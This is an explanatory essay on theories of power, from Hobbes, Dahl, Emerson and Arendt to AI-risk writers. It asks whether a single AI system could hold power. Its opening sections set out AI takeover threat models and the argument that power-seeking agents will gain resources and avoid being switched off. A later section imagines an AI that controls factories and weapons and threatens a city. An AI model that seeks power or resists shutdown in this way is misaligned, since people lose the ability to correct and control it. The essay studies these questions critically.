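# Relational and collective accounts of power, and whether an AI could hold it

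## Power as one agent's capacity, and the accounts that deny it

Power, in social and political theory, is roughly the ability to make a difference to things that matter in people's lives. Theorists agree on little beyond that. Many call power an "essentially contested" concept, though others dispute that label, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). One old view treats power as something a single agent has. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described a person's power as the "present means" to obtain some future good. On a rival view, power exists only between one agent and another. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern statement of this view in 1957, when he wrote that one person has power over another to the extent that he can make the other do something he would not otherwise do.

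Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence mostly assume the Hobbesian view, or capacity account, on which power is an agent's own ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The central fear is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control and deprive humanity of power. On relational accounts, however, no agent can have power alone. On collective accounts, power belongs to a group acting together and never to one of its members. If either kind of account is right, it is unclear what a single AI system would be seizing, and whether that should make anyone less worried.

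### The capacity account in arguments about AI

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a version of the capacity account that later writers on AI have borrowed. He defines power as whatever is useful, in a given environment, to many kinds of agent with many different aims. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts the definition but leaves out the qualification about the environment. The qualification is worth keeping because the same resource can give an agent power in one place and be useless in another, as a bag of gold would be on an empty island. Carlsmith's own examples of useful resources include money, infrastructure, energy, computing power, skilled labour and social influence, and half of these are useful only where there are other people to pay, employ or persuade.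 So a capacity account need not ignore other people, since it counts them among the things an agent can use.

Suppose an AI system has a goal, makes plans to reach it, and understands the world well enough to see how more money or computing power would affect those plans. By this definition, power helps with most goals, so it will very likely help with this one. A system that looks for effective plans will therefore tend to find plans in which it gains power and stays switched on, whatever its goal is.

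Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same instruments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. The system need not want power in any human sense; it gathers resources and keeps its options open because those strategies work. The reasoning has changed little over the years, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats it. Carlsmith also cites a small experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The agents got no direct reward for touching these objects, but they learned to take control of them and lock them in place, because the objects strongly affected who was seen. Carlsmith gives the result limited weight, because the environment was very simple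 and he thinks it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents.

For a more exact definition Carlsmith refers his readers to the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose work the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and criticises. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries some reward. They measure the power of being in state *s* by how well the agent could expect to do from there, given uncertainty about which states will turn out to be rewarding:

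$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

*R* assigns a reward to every state. *V\** is the total reward the agent collects if it acts as well as possible from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. 𝔼 is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, there might be ten states, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0, where each state is equally likely to be the rewarded one. If the agent can move in one step to any of six of them and remain there, its power is 0.6. If it is in a state it can never leave, its power is 0.1. Such models often represent being switched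 off this way.

This formula includes only one agent. Other people appear, if at all, as features of the surroundings that make some states easier to reach than others.

The definition alone does not settle how any system will behave. Carlsmith himself calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes a conceivable exception, a system that runs an electrical grid and plans cleverly to send current to only one of two towns but never considers a plan that involves gaining power. Thorstad objects more strongly. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his own goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. There is even less reason to conclude that an agent would pursue power to the point of disempowering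 humanity. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it will predict much, except perhaps about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. None of the three questions whether one agent could have power by itself.

### Power-to, power-over and power-with

Theorists of power distinguish three kinds. Power-to is the ability to bring things about. Power-over is the ability to get another agent to do what it would not otherwise do. Power-with is the ability of several agents to achieve a shared end by acting together. This last notion goes back to the American management theorist Mary Parker Follett.

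Power to, power over and power with can all be found in a basketball team. A player has the power to sink a free throw. The coach has power over the players, with their consent, because she decides how they train and who plays in which position. Bales takes this example from the philosopher Amy Allen. The five players on court have power with one another because together they can run a passing move that none of them could run alone.

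A player left alone in the gym can still sink free throws, but she cannot run the passing move, and a coach left alone has nobody to direct. Power-to, at least in simple cases, does not require other people to be present, while power-over and power-with do. A defender of the capacity account will say that the lone player still has a modest kind of power, while a critic will say that she has a skill and that "power" is the wrong word for it.

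Bales reads both Carlsmith's definition and the thesis of instrumental convergence as claims about power-to, so he thinks the step from powerful AI to powerless humans needs its own argument. Other writers warn against separating the terms too sharply. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* follows Allen in treating them as facets of power that presuppose one another. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, combines them by defining an agent's social power as its capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. This is still a capacity account, but it includes helpers and opponents. Hardly anyone denies that other people usually matter to power, but the accounts disagree about whether an agent could have any power without them.

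### Four challenges to the capacity account

The political theorist Hannah Arendt held that power belongs to people who act together and never to an individual. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault described power as a shifting web of relations that runs through a whole society, so nobody holds it the way one holds a tool. Consent theory traces a ruler's power to the obedience of the ruled, who can withdraw it. The American philosopher John Searle argued that institutional power, such as a president's or a landlord's, comes with a status that exists only because a community accepts it.

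Stated that briefly, consent theory is ambiguous. It could mean that a ruler's power is simply people's obedience, or that the ruler has power of his own but would lose it if people stopped obeying. This important ambiguity appears throughout the debate.

### Constitutive and causal claims

The constitutive claim about power is that without relations or joint action there is nothing that counts as power, much as there is no marriage without two spouses. The causal claim is that, as a matter of fact, nobody can rule or prevail for long without the cooperation of others, much as nobody can cross a desert on foot without water. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "constitutive conception" of power, on which power makes people and their social world what they are. That is a different idea. There power does the constituting, whereas in the constitutive claim the relations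 do.)

Either claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose a general's troops stop obeying him the night before he means to seize the capital, but he has an arsenal of automatic weapons that he can launch and resupply alone from a bunker. He uses it, the defenders die or flee, and he holds the city for twenty years with no one's help. The causal claim is then false. The constitutive claim may still be true, since someone who accepts it can say that the general had weapons but no power from the night his troops stopped obeying him.

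Suppose now that the general has no arsenal. No one is there to obey his orders, he is soon jailed, and the same happens to every would-be ruler without followers. The causal claim is then true, but the constitutive claim may well be false. One can hold that the power was the general's own all along and that he merely got it from his troops. Similarly, a clerk's savings are her own, even though they come from her employer and will run out if her wages stop.

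Only the causal claim predicts anything. Two historians who agree on every fact about the general in his bunker, but disagree about whether to call what he has "power", will expect the same things to happen in the city tomorrow. By contrast, a single ruler who lasts without cooperation would refute the causal claim. The constitutive claim may still be worth defending, because it can help describe what a conqueror lacks that an elected leader has, or what people lose when they can no longer act together. But to have a reason to expect the conqueror to fail, we need evidence for the causal claim.

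The capacity account is in the same position. Carlsmith says that power is useful "almost by definition", but no definition can settle whether AI systems will seek it or succeed in getting it.

### A test case

Imagine one AI system that controls factories, money and weapons without any human support. The factories run without workers, and their machines can repair one another and build more machines. The weapons need no crews, and only the system can access the money. Nobody works for the system, takes orders from it or thinks it has a right to anything it controls. It also has no other AI systems as partners.

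No such system exists, but people who worry about takeover have something close to it in mind. Carlsmith lists financial resources and physical infrastructure such as factories among the things a power-seeking system might try to get. Bales observes that a sufficiently advanced system would probably gain little from human labour, because it could do the work better itself. Human rulers have always needed other people to grow food and fight for them, so the historical evidence for the causal claim comes entirely from rulers who depended on others.

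The case raises the separate questions of whether what the system has is power and whether the system could keep it. The money in the description also depends on other people more than it may appear to, because it buys nothing unless somebody is willing to accept it as payment, whereas a factory will make steel and a missile will fly whether or not anyone approves of their owner.

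## Power as a relation between agents

Relational theorists think all power depends on other people, as money does, so even a complete description of one agent would leave out how much power that agent has. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) complained that researchers kept asking who the powerful people in a community were, as if power were a personal trait. He argued that saying someone "has power" is empty unless we specify over whom, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another.

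An exact version of the view has to specify which relation counts. Dahl proposed one based on probability, and Emerson one based on dependence.

### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl compares two people who give orders to traffic. A man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right side of the road, and they do. He has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman at a junction where most cars normally go straight orders them to turn, and they do. He has power over the drivers, because his order changes what they do.

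Dahl measures this change with two probabilities. Let *w* be something A can do and *x* a response B might make. The amount of A's power over B is then

$$M = P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does } w) - P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does not do } w)$$

The letter *M* comes from *Macht*, the German word for power. Dahl's main example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so *M* is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so *M* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Similarly, a President whose televised appeal raises the chance that the Senate will vote for higher taxes from 0.1 to 0.4 has a power of 0.3. *M* can also be negative. If a boy would have stayed at home, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn,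 his father has a "negative power" of −1 over his staying at home.

Dahl adds that A must act before B responds and that there must be some connection between them. The order of events can show that the apparent power-holder is not the real one. In one of his examples, the president of a company announces new policies and his top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had proposed every one of them to him beforehand.

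Each value of *M* applies to one respondent, one response and one way of bringing it about. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought there was no way to say which of them had more power, because any common scale for the two would be arbitrary. He also knew of no satisfactory way to combine the values for different relations. In the capacity account, by contrast, the formula of Turner and colleagues averages over an agent's possible goals to produce a single number for its power in a given state.

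### Emerson's dependence principle

Dahl's measure shows that Jones gives way but does not explain why. Emerson offers an explanation, which is that B gives way to A because B needs something from A. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and he equates it with B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA} \qquad\qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A controls, and falls as those things become easier to get elsewhere. Emerson leaves the exact function to empirical research, so his equations give the direction of a change in power but not its size.

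One of his examples is a home builder who needs a loan. Suppose, with invented figures, that the builder expects to make $30,000 on a house and that only one agency will lend to him. The agency can demand up to $30,000 in extra fees before he gives up the project. Then he finds another lender, whose loan would cost him $5,000 more than the first agency's ordinary terms, so he will leave if the first agency demands more than $5,000 extra. Its power over him has fallen by five-sixths, although it has as much money as before. The builder's power over the agency has not risen, since the agency needs his business no more than it did.

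Emerson thinks an unequal relation can become more equal in four ways. The builder could find another supplier, lose interest in building, or make the agency value his business more, for instance by giving it prestige. He could also join with other builders, so that the agency could no longer turn to one of them when another refused its terms. Emerson thinks two parties who depend on each other equally still have power, because each may have a great deal of control over the other.

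Pratto (2020) restates the principle in terms of needs, and points out that power shifts over time because people's needs and options do. Emerson reports two experiments in which group members conformed more when they wanted more from the group, and less when other groups accepted them. These results are evidence that dependence produces compliance, but they do not show that power is a relation, since a defender of the capacity account would expect the same results.

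Threats are harder to fit into the scheme. An armed robber supplies nothing that his victim wanted before they met. Emerson believed his notion of dependence covered most, if not all, forms of power, and it can cover this one if we say that the victim depends on the robber for his life. But the builder's remedies, giving up on the house or borrowing elsewhere, then seem much weaker when applied to the victim, because he cannot stop wanting to live and only the robber can choose to spare him.

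### Power that runs through third parties

The American philosopher Thomas Wartenberg argued that power over someone usually works through third parties who are not present. A student, for example, fears a failing grade mainly because of what other people will do when they see it. Tanabe (1998), in *Social Power and Education*, applies Wartenberg's account to schools. Teachers give grades, and college admissions staff choose students by those grades, so teachers control which colleges their students can attend. Teachers would lose that control if admissions staff ignored the grades.

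A teacher with this kind of power seldom needs to use it openly. Tanabe notes that students speak in turn without being threatened, since they know the teacher will grade their participation. Some of her power also doesn't require colleges to do anything. A boy who has come to think of himself as "only a 'C' student" may never apply to a prestigious one.

Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, gives a similar example from an office. A boss can fire an employee only if the personnel department stops his pay, the guards keep him out of the building, the computer staff close his account and his colleagues stop working with him. Menge then imagines that they all do this because they adore the boss and cannot bear to see her sad. She can still make people work late, but she would lose this ability if she became less lovable. Menge infers that we can learn little from her ability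 about what bosses elsewhere can do. He doubts that a general theory of power is possible, because the conditions that support power vary so much between settings.

Under Abizadeh's definition of social power, these third parties can count as an agent's helpers. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, counts four places in the definition and proposes to revise it. In the case of Jones, the teacher is the agent, the outcome is that Jones reads the book, the colleges assist by taking grades seriously, and Jones resists. Without the colleges, the teacher could make the same threat and Jones would stay at the beach. The definition also makes it easy to see that the same arrangement can give one person power with some people and power over others at the same time.

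### The reply from Morriss and Dowding

Abizadeh's definition is still about what one agent can do. The political theorists Peter Morriss and Keith Dowding think that any sensible account of power must be about this. On their view, A's power over B is A's ability to change what B does. That ability depends partly on other people, but this doesn't mean that they share it. Most abilities depend on something outside the agent. For example, a swimmer needs water, but the ability to swim still belongs to the swimmer alone.

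Dowding's definitions follow this pattern. As *Power and luck* (2012) quotes them, "outcome power" is an actor's ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes, and "social power" is an actor's ability to do this by deliberately changing others' incentives. Since changing someone's incentives is one way to bring about an outcome, social power is a kind of outcome power, and power-over is a kind of power-to.

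Dowding also wants to separate power from luck. A legislator who happens to agree with the majority on everything will see all his favourite laws pass, but that does not make him powerful. Whether he is powerful depends on what would happen if his colleagues wanted something else. Dowding therefore defines an actor's power as the probability that he gets what he wants if he acts, across all possible worlds that are the same as ours except for the preferences of other actors. Since the definition already covers every possible set of those preferences, an actor's power stays the same when the people around him change their minds.

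This works well for the legislator but badly for the teacher. Two teachers might differ only in that admissions staff respect the grades of one and despise the grades of the other. If "other actors" includes the admissions staff, both teachers have the same power, which is hard to believe. Dowding says that agents have power within structures, so he could treat the colleges' admissions practices as part of the structure and hold them fixed. But then we have to find out who cooperates with a teacher before we can work out how much power she has, which is Wartenberg's point.

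Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), objects to the reply on different grounds. She argues that power-to is itself a matter of social relations, so power-to and power-over are two aspects of one thing. If other people's preferences affect whether Dowding's actor has outcome power, she says, then having outcome power means being able to get one's way despite those preferences, which is just social power. Her argument is plausible for legislators and teachers, who are surrounded by people with preferences, but less so for someone who has no one else to deal with.

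### The castaway and the key

A castaway alone on an island can catch fish, light fires and build a hut. On Dahl's measure his power is undefined, because there is no one else whose behaviour he could change. On Emerson's account he has none, because no one depends on him. Morriss and Dowding can credit him with some power. On Dowding's definition, it is his chance of getting what he wants if he tries, since there are no other actors whose preferences could vary.

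One morning a woman who does not know how to fish washes ashore. By evening the man can get her to carry water and tend the fire in return for food. A month later she has learned to fish, and she tells him to carry his own water. His power over her has risen and fallen, though his strength, skills and possessions have stayed the same.

The relational theorist can explain the rise and fall, but she must concede that the man gained power over the woman, rather than the reverse, because he could fish. Emerson leaves personal skills and possessions out of his general theory because their relevance varies endlessly from one relation to another. In any particular relation, though, they help decide who depends on whom. So the castaway already had, while alone, an ability that would give him power as soon as a hungry person arrived. A relational theorist may refuse to call that ability "power", but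 she still has to treat it as important.

The key raises a slightly different problem. It used to open a front door, but a locksmith has since fitted a new lock. The key seems to have lost a power because it no longer opens the door, but it also seems to have kept that power because its shape hasn't changed.

Morriss has a term for each answer. An agent's "ability" is everything it could bring about if certain conditions held, while its "ableness" is only what it can bring about in the conditions that actually hold. The key has kept its ability to open locks of the old pattern but has lost its ableness to open this door. A teacher whose grades the colleges have stopped reading is in the same position. Pansardi would call ableness "power" and drop the extra term. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi* (2012), Morriss denies that she has shown his distinction to be redundant. He seems to be right,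 because we need both notions to say that the teacher has lost her influence but would need no new skill to regain it.

The distinction creates a difficulty for the capacity theorist, however. If by "power" he means ableness, he must concede that an agent can gain or lose power without changing in any way, so we cannot find out how much power it has by examining the agent alone. If he means ability, the agent keeps its power whatever happens around it, but we cannot infer from that power what the agent can actually do in its circumstances.

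The relational theorist has to concede that a power can depend on a relation and still belong to one party. Whether a key can open a door depends on the lock, but the power to open it belongs to the key. The step from "power depends on other people" to "power exists only between people" therefore needs an argument, and neither Dahl nor Emerson gives much of one. Dahl simply proposes that we agree to treat power as a relation among people. If "power" means power-over, the second, constitutive claim is true but trivial, because power over someone requires another person. The claim is false if "power" also includes power-to, since the castaway is a counterexample.

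### Whether an AI system can hold power over people

Dahl, Emerson and Wartenberg all put an agent in the position of A, unlike Foucault, who describes power relations in which nobody holds the power. Dahl limits A to human beings and human groups, but only for convenience. He admits that people also use the word "power" when talking about animals and objects, but says that considering only people will be enough work. Calculating *M* does not require A to be human.

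The definition also does not require A to be an agent, so it would cover a hurricane, which greatly raises the chance that people will leave town. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, a later paper by Abizadeh, deals with this by separating the power of intentional agents from the causal powers that any object can have. An AI system might then be like the policeman at the junction, who holds power over drivers, like the hurricane, which merely affects people, or like the policeman's whistle, through which someone else holds power.

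In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) proposes a rough test, by which A very probably holds power over B if A can make a substantial difference to B and can do otherwise, and if no one else effectively controls A. A program that applies rules its owners wrote fails the test, and the people who put it in place hold the power. But if a system has learned its own behaviour, and works at a speed and scale that its makers cannot effectively control, Lazar says that perhaps the system itself exercises power. He adds that it would not need to be conscious or a moral agent to do so. He regards conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases.

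*Machine learning and power relations* (Maas 2022) instead attributes power to the people who build and use such systems. Its example is a bank that uses a machine-learning system to decide who gets a loan. The applicant needs approval and cannot give it to himself, so he depends on the bank and, through the system, on the developers who designed it. By Emerson's reasoning, this dependence gives them power over him. One objection is that so many people help to build a system that each has little influence. Maas replies that we should consider their influence together. Because the system is opaque and learns from data, it is also hard to hold anyone to account for its decisions. The republican tradition in political philosophy defines domination as power that is both superior and unaccountable. Domination is wrong even when the powerful are kind, because they can always change their minds.

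Lazar and Maas start from much the same fact, that the makers of a learning system do not fully control or understand what it decides. Lazar takes this as a reason to think that power may have passed to the system, while Maas thinks it makes the developers' power more objectionable. They can both be right if we specify, as Dahl recommends, what the power is over. The bank decides whether applicants face the system and can go back to human loan officers tomorrow, but it may have no say in whether the system approves a particular applicant. Similarly, if an employer can dismiss a manager but never reviews her decisions, we would say that both have power over the staff.

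The comparison with a manager, however, assumes that the system is some kind of agent, and the fact that no one controls it does not establish that. Suppose the bank gave out loans by lottery. The draw would greatly affect the applicants, it could have come out otherwise, and no one would control it, yet nobody would say that the lottery machine had power over them. So "able to do otherwise" in Lazar's test has to mean something like choosing between options in light of a goal, not just that the result could have been different. A trained formula that turns an applicant's history into a credit score seems closer to the lottery. The case for putting a system in the position of A is much better if it adjusts its arguments to each user until the user agrees, since it then seems closer to the manager.

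A system's power over any one person might be tiny and still matter. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent. If there are ten million voters and a persuasive system raises each one's chance of voting for its candidate from 0.5 to 0.502, its power over each voter is 0.002 on Dahl's measure, and the candidate can expect to win by about 40,000 votes. Whether the power belongs to the system or to the company that runs it depends on who chose the candidate. If the company did, the system is like Dahl's company president, who announces policies that the head of sales has already given him.

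An AI system that controlled factories and weapons without any human support would not be anyone's instrument. If it threatened a city and so raised the chance that people would evacuate from 0.01 to 0.99, its power over them by *M* would be 0.98, the same as Dahl's over Jones. If it fired without warning, *M* would not count the attack, because the victims would have no response to make. Lazar would count it, since he treats breaking someone's arm as an exercise of power in its own right. On Emerson's equations, the system would have about as much power over people as an agent can have, because they would depend on it for their lives. It would depend on them for nothing, so they would have no power over it. Bales points out that how a system could get from general abilities to such a position is a separate question, but the relational account gives no reason to deny that a system in that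 position would have power.

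## Arendt: power as acting together, and its contrast with violence

A bank robber can make a cashier hand over money that she would otherwise have kept. Dahl and Emerson would both say that he has a great deal of power over her, but the political theorist Hannah Arendt would say that he has no power, only violence. She understood violence as the use of instruments to force an outcome, and called it the opposite of power.

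Arendt had fled Nazi Germany and was living in the United States when student revolts spread in the late 1960s and parts of the left began to praise violence. She responded with an essay, *Reflections on Violence* (1969), and a short book, *On Violence* (1970), which repeats the essay's argument and adds exact definitions. The American philosopher Richard Bernstein, in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* (2011), traces both works to a heated panel discussion in New York on the legitimacy of violence.

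### Power as effective command

Arendt was attacking the view that power means imposing one's will on others, which she found in writers who agreed on little else. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance to assert one's own will against the resistance of others. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills called violence "the ultimate kind of power", and Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political writer, thought the essence of power was command. Arendt argues that if they are right, no power can be greater than the kind that Mao Zedong said "grows out of the barrel of a gun", and it becomes hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. On Dahl's measure, for instance, a gunman who could make every driver at the junction turn would score as high as the policeman.

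Arendt finds the idea that power rests on citizens' support in Athens, in Rome and among the revolutionaries of the eighteenth century, who wanted laws to depend on the support of citizens who had consented to them. The American statesman James Madison wrote that "all governments rest on opinion", and Arendt thinks this is as true of monarchies as of democracies. Jouvenel himself remarked that a king, being only one man, needs the general support of society more than any other form of government does. Arendt admits that it is tempting to see power as a cover for violence, because governments use violence as a last resort against invaders and criminals.

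### Five terms

Arendt complains that political scientists assume power, strength, force, authority and violence are all means by which some people rule others, and so use the words as synonyms. She gives each word its own meaning.

For Arendt, power is the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group, never to an individual, and lasts only as long as the group stays together. A politician "in power" is someone whom a number of people have empowered to act in their name, and he loses that power if they disperse. For example, she thought students held the strongest power on the Berkeley campus simply because they outnumbered everyone else.

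Strength, by contrast, belongs to one person or thing independently of others. Bernstein's example is Aeneas in Virgil's battle scenes. Arendt thinks that when we call someone a "powerful man", we are speaking metaphorically and mean that he is strong. The castaway alone on his island therefore had strength but no power. She reserves "force" for the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "the forces of nature", so a hurricane that empties a town has force.

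People with authority don't need to threaten or persuade, because others recognise their authority without question. A priest can grant valid absolution while drunk, since his authority comes from his office. A father can lose his authority by beating his child, but also by arguing with him, because arguing treats the child as an equal. Arendt's small example of authority failing is a New York subway train whose doors stopped working. The passengers refused to get off when the staff asked them to, and the line shut down for four hours, affecting more than fifty thousand people.

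Violence needs implements. A knife or a gun multiplies a person's natural strength, and sufficiently advanced weapons can replace it altogether. One machine gunner can hold hundreds of well-organised people at bay. Arendt distinguishes violence from power, strength, force and authority, but she thinks the five usually occur in combination. She says that nothing is more common than power and violence together, and that it is very rare to find either alone.

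The British political theorist Steven Lukes objected in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that Arendt had merely redefined the word. He thought her definition hid the power some people exercise over others, the main thing students of power had wanted to understand. Bernstein concedes that her definitions seem arbitrary at first and do not match how ordinary speakers or political theorists use the words. He replies that they belong to a larger picture of politics, in which citizens with different viewpoints meet as equals, start new things and settle their affairs by persuasion. His reply explains why Arendt reserved the word for people acting together, but it gives others no reason to stop using it for domination.

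Lukes's complaint matters more because Arendt's other four terms don't seem to cover everything she removed from "power". For example, Emerson's lender could demand large extra fees from a builder who had nowhere else to borrow. The lender uses no weapon, and the builder pays because he needs the loan, not out of respect for the lender, so this is neither violence nor authority. "Force of circumstances" seems a poor fit too, because somebody at the lender decides what to charge.

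### Why violence depends on power

Even if we let Arendt use the words as she likes, she still has to show that governments need what she calls power. Her argument has four steps:

1. Power needs numbers, whereas violence needs instruments and can, up to a point, do without numbers.
2. A government's instruments of violence work only while the people who hold them obey.
3. Whether they obey depends on opinion, and on how many people share it.
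4. Therefore, a government's violence depends on its power.

Arendt describes the extreme form of power as all against one, and the extreme form of violence as one against all. Most governments are somewhere in between, and even a tyrant needs some helpers. But she doesn't measure power by the number of people on each side. She discusses small groups of unarmed students who broke up large lectures, although most of the audience had voted for normal teaching. In one German case, a single dissenter among several hundred students did this. She denies that they succeeded by violence. In her view, the majority refused to use its power and became an ally of the minority by merely looking on.

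Arendt makes her point about instruments in reply to theorists who thought modern weapons had made revolution much less likely. She argues that the gap between a state's arsenal and the rebels' beer bottles and petrol bombs has always been so wide that better weapons hardly matter. Governments would win every contest of weapons, but only if their soldiers were prepared to fight. During a clash at Berkeley, one National Guardsman threw down his arms and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more. The authorities sent him for a psychiatric examination, but they could not have dealt with a whole army's refusal that way.

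Arendt says little about why obedience should rest on opinion rather than on orders, but we can supply a reason. If each soldier obeys only because another would shoot him for refusing, we still have to explain why that other soldier would shoot. It seems that someone must be willing to act without being threatened.

Arendt's argument shows that rulers depend on what people believe, but not that they depend on people's approval. Suppose a hundred guards all hate a dictator, but each expects the other ninety-nine to obey him and to shoot anyone who refuses. Then all hundred may obey. Their obedience rests on opinion, since it might collapse if they learned what the others really thought, but the opinion is about one another and not about the dictator's merits. Arendt calls civil obedience the outward sign of "support and consent", but these guards obey without consenting.

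The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different worry in *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power* (1977). He thought that even sincere support might result from structural force, meaning social arrangements that quietly prevent people from having the discussions in which they would form their own convictions. Suppose some tenants have never heard anyone question the landlord's right to half their crop, and would defend it if asked. Nobody has threatened them or lied to them. By Arendt's definitions this is power without violence, but Habermas thinks something has gone badly wrong that her account misses.

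Arendt accepts that support can sometimes be corrupted, because organised misinformation can form people's opinions, though she denies that television or advertising can do so in a free society. Gail Presbey, in *Hannah Arendt on Power, Consent, and Coercion* (1992), finds in Arendt's works a scale from free consent through manipulation, lies and threats to physical constraint. On Presbey's reading, a government that relies on manipulation or lies can be powerful, because people still put their energies into its plans, whereas one that has to threaten them or drag them away is losing its power. Presbey adds that governments built on lies risk exposure. But that risk is a check only where someone has lied, and no one has in the case of the tenants.

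### Hungary, France, Czechoslovakia and slavery

Arendt uses historical cases to show that governments fall when people stop obeying them. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the government's weapons passed to the rebels within a few hours, which fits her argument. But Soviet troops, who were still obeying orders, then crushed the revolution. The violence still depended on people, but these were another country's soldiers, whom Hungarian opinion could not disarm.

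In France in May 1968, students set out to challenge the university system and, to their own astonishment, nearly brought down the whole system of government. Arendt thinks it did not become a revolution because nobody except President Charles de Gaulle was ready to take over. He travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other commanders, and she infers that he was seeking their support, because he would not have had to leave Paris if giving orders had been enough. In the original essay, Arendt lists the concessions she believed he made in return, including an amnesty for General Salan, one of his enemies.

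The visit also illustrates Habermas's main criticism, that Arendt left out strategic action, in which people try to get their way by anticipating what others will do instead of seeking agreement with them. De Gaulle's bargain looks like a good example, and a theory of power should account for it. Presbey reports that Habermas accepted strategic action as part of politics, while Arendt did not want to call it political at all. Arendt could reply that de Gaulle was collecting power that already existed, and that bargaining would not have helped him if the army had dissolved. Habermas could agree with much of this. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), he valued her attention to the origin of power, as opposed to its use. Flynn, in *Communicative Power*, explains that he later adapted her idea, holding that all political power derives from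 the "communicative power" of citizens. So his complaint is mainly that she explains how people generate power but neglects how they compete for it and use it.

The French case raises a further difficulty. Arendt says that regimes without any power have often survived for long periods, because nobody tested them or because they were lucky enough to avoid a war. If so, a regime that falls has lost its power, but so may one that survives. We would need some independent sign of lost power, such as soldiers ignoring orders, before a regime's survival could count for or against her account.

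Czechoslovakia in 1968 is a harder case for Arendt. Soviet tanks met a population that resisted entirely without violence, and she calls this a textbook confrontation between violence and power "in their pure states". She thinks violence will almost certainly win such a clash. An occupier will still find it difficult to rule without local support, and will immediately try to set up a government of collaborators. She took the invasion as a sign that Soviet power was shrinking, and she may have been right, though communist rule in Czechoslovakia lasted another twenty-one years.

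The invasion was also probably not a case of pure violence. Thousands of people, including the tank crews and their officers, had to act together to get the tanks to Prague. By Arendt's own definition, the invading army therefore had power as well as weapons, and the case is better described as one group's power and violence against another group's power.

Slavery is a clearer example of the same point. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, and Arendt argues that the masters ruled through organised solidarity with one another, not through better weapons as such. She cites the Greek writer Xenophon, who praised the city-state because its citizens acted as unpaid bodyguards to one another against their slaves. The power that kept slaves down was therefore the masters' own and did not need the slaves' consent. A small group that acts together can apparently have more power than a large one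 that cannot.

Arendt's cases mostly support the claim that a ruler needs somebody's backing, which may come from a class of slaveholders or a foreign army. Consent theorists such as the American political scientist Gene Sharp come close to a stronger claim, that violence depends on the support of its victims. If that were true, the victims could always end the violence by withdrawing their support.

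### Why violence cannot create power

Arendt holds that violence "can destroy power; it is utterly incapable of creating it". Presbey explains that people who want to act together have to meet and talk. Soldiers can stop them from meeting by firing on crowds or imposing a curfew, and informers can make them afraid to talk. If that fails, a government can kill them all. Arendt thought that the Indian leader Mohandas Gandhi succeeded with non-violent resistance because he faced England. Against Stalin or Hitler, she says, the same strategy would have ended in "massacre and submission".

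Arendt still saw some hope of resisting such enemies. In her book on Adolf Eichmann's trial, she recommended the story of wartime Denmark to every student of politics. As Bernstein recounts in *Violence*, the Danes refused to help the Nazis round up Danish Jews, warned them to hide, and took them to Sweden in fishing boats. The rescuers succeeded by moving people out of reach of German weapons, so they did not have to confront those weapons directly.

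Presbey adds figures that Arendt cites from the Netherlands, where 519 of 103,000 Jews survived when there was full cooperation with the Nazis, compared with 40 to 45 per cent of the 20,000 to 25,000 who went into hiding. Presbey takes this as evidence that refusing to comply takes power away from a government. The comparison is suggestive, but those who hid may have had more money or more friends willing to shelter them, so we cannot tell how many others would have survived by hiding.

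Arendt's claim that violence never creates power is partly a matter of definition. A man who obeys only because someone is pointing a gun at him is not acting in concert with the gunman, so the gun has created no power in her sense. This definitional part is her version of the constitutive claim, and no event could refute it.

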